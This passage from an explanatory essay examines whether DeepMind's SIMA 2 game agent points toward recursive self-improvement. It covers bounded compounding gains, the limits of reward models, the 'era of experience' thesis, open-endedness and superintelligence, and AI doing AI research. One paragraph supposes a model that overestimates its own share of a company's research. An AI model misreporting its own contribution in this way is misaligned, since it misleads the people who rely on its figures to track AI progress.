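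Another way would be to use the improved agent as the next task setter or reward model. This is technically plausible because SIMA 2 is a Gemini model. Practice at putting out campfires might make a model better at recognising when one is out. But learning to play games lowered SIMA 2's scores in mathematics and science, so the retrained model could also be a worse judge than the original.

Even a closed loop might not get very far. Suppose that every improvement leads to another one *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement is:

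first improvement × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = first improvement ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is only twice the first improvement. If *r* is 0.9, the total is ten times the first improvement, but it still has a limit. The total keeps growing without limit only if *r* stays at 1 or above. In practice *r* would probably change, for instance by falling as the easy improvements run out.

SIMA 2's gains could not reach the other models, so *r* was effectively zero for the process as a whole. Nobody has measured how large *r* would be in a system like SIMA 2 if the parts were connected.

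### Where the gains might stop

A sceptic could argue that the loop only transfers Gemini's existing knowledge to the agent, so the agent can never surpass its teachers. This is partly true, because Gemini models choose the tasks and determine what counts as success. If the reward model can't distinguish a sturdy shelter from one about to collapse, its scores give the agent no reason to build the sturdy one.

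But the teachers didn't already have the skills that the agent learned. Without game training, even Gemini Pro failed nearly all the automatic tests. SIMA 2 had to find out which key presses would put out a fire in ASKA, while the reward model only had to recognise the result. Faldor and colleagues note that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing one.

SIMA 2's agent can learn to play better than its reward model could, as long as the reward model still gives better attempts higher scores. AlphaGo had no such limit, because the rules of Go determine the winner however strong the players are. SIMA 2's reward model may become less reliable as the tasks get harder, and more practice would then teach the agent mistakes instead of improving its play.

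The range of worlds is another limit. AdA's progress levelled off despite its 25 billion task variants, so a huge number of environments doesn't guarantee enough variety. Genie 3 can generate a new street every time, but if the task is always to walk to something, the agent will eventually have little left to learn. Clune makes the same point about self-play, arguing that agents won't learn to write poetry however much virtual football they play against themselves.

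Such limits can change. AdA learned to handle a wider range of environments when its model was larger or it had more tasks to practise. Genie 4 and later models may similarly give SIMA more to learn, although people, rather than SIMA, would have improved Genie.

Clune acknowledged in 2019 that his approach might need orders of magnitude more computing power than was available. Computers have improved a lot since, but we can't estimate how many further rounds of SIMA 2's loop would be worthwhile without knowing how much computing power each round used or how quickly the gains shrank.

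### Would endless learning lead to superintelligence?

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the optimistic case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicting that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Today's language models learn mostly from what people have written, which makes it harder for them to discover things that nobody knows yet. Crouse (2025) connects the argument to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*.

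Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from what actually happens in the environment, instead of from people judging an action before they have seen its results. SIMA 2 partly does this. Its reward model scores the whole attempt, so the agent can succeed in a way that nobody demonstrated. But that model learned largely from human data, and people adjusted its prompt to match human preferences. In Genie 3, even the results of the agent's actions come from a model. AlphaProof's rewards have a much firmer basis, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof.

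SIMA 2 also doesn't fit well with Sutton's earlier views. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come from machines that learn with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge. SIMA 2 starts with a lot of human knowledge, from Gemini and from recordings of people playing. This knowledge makes its early practice much more productive, but it's too soon to tell whether it also limits what the agent can eventually discover.

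Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended. They reason that a system more capable than people at a wide range of tasks would have to keep finding solutions that people hadn't thought of. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a fixed dataset in advance that would teach a system to do this.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as a task. A system that performed every existing job better than any person but never discovered anything new would arguably be superintelligent without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues could reply that making discoveries is itself a task, in which case their conclusion follows almost directly from the definition.

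Even if they are right that open-endedness is necessary for superintelligence, it isn't sufficient. AlphaGo is open-ended by their definition, yet it can only play Go. An agent that kept discovering new ways to play ASKA might be just as limited.

Hughes and colleagues also point out that open-ended systems are difficult to direct because they become less predictable by design. They want people to be able to understand what such a system produces, both for safety and because a system that nobody can learn from is no longer open-ended for human observers. A superintelligence could stop being open-ended in this sense while still making discoveries that only it can follow.

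Google DeepMind nonetheless connects SIMA 2 with these larger ambitions. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is listed as a contributor to the technical report, and the SIMA Team's announcement calls the agent a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an agent can go on learning short game tasks after the human demonstrations end. That would be useful in a general AI system, but the results are very weak evidence of how close anyone is to building one.

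### AI that does AI research

A more direct route to recursive self-improvement is for AI to do the work of AI researchers. If a model writes better training code or designs a better experiment, its successor may be more capable and contribute more to the next round. Programming and research skills matter much more for this than skill in a survival game.

This would also be difficult to measure. An AI company might estimate that the share of its research led by its own model has risen from almost nothing to a quarter. If the company used the same model to make the estimate, the figure would have a weakness similar to that of SIMA 2's scores, because a model that overestimated its own contribution would make the rise look larger than it was.

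Even an accurate figure wouldn't tell the company how much faster its AI was improving. Suppose that a quarter of a project's work suddenly took no time at all, while the rest took as long as before. The whole project would then take 75% of the original time, making it about 1.33 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

The real effect could be smaller, because the model's work takes time and people have to check it. It could also be larger, if the model runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. To find *r* for this process, the company would need to measure how much the model's work improves the next model, and how much more that improved model contributes to the one after it.

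Still, measurements like these would track AI development itself, which SIMA 2's scores do not. If models did a growing share of that work, and each new model arrived sooner or improved more as a result, that would be recursive self-improvement even if none of them learned to play games such as ASKA.
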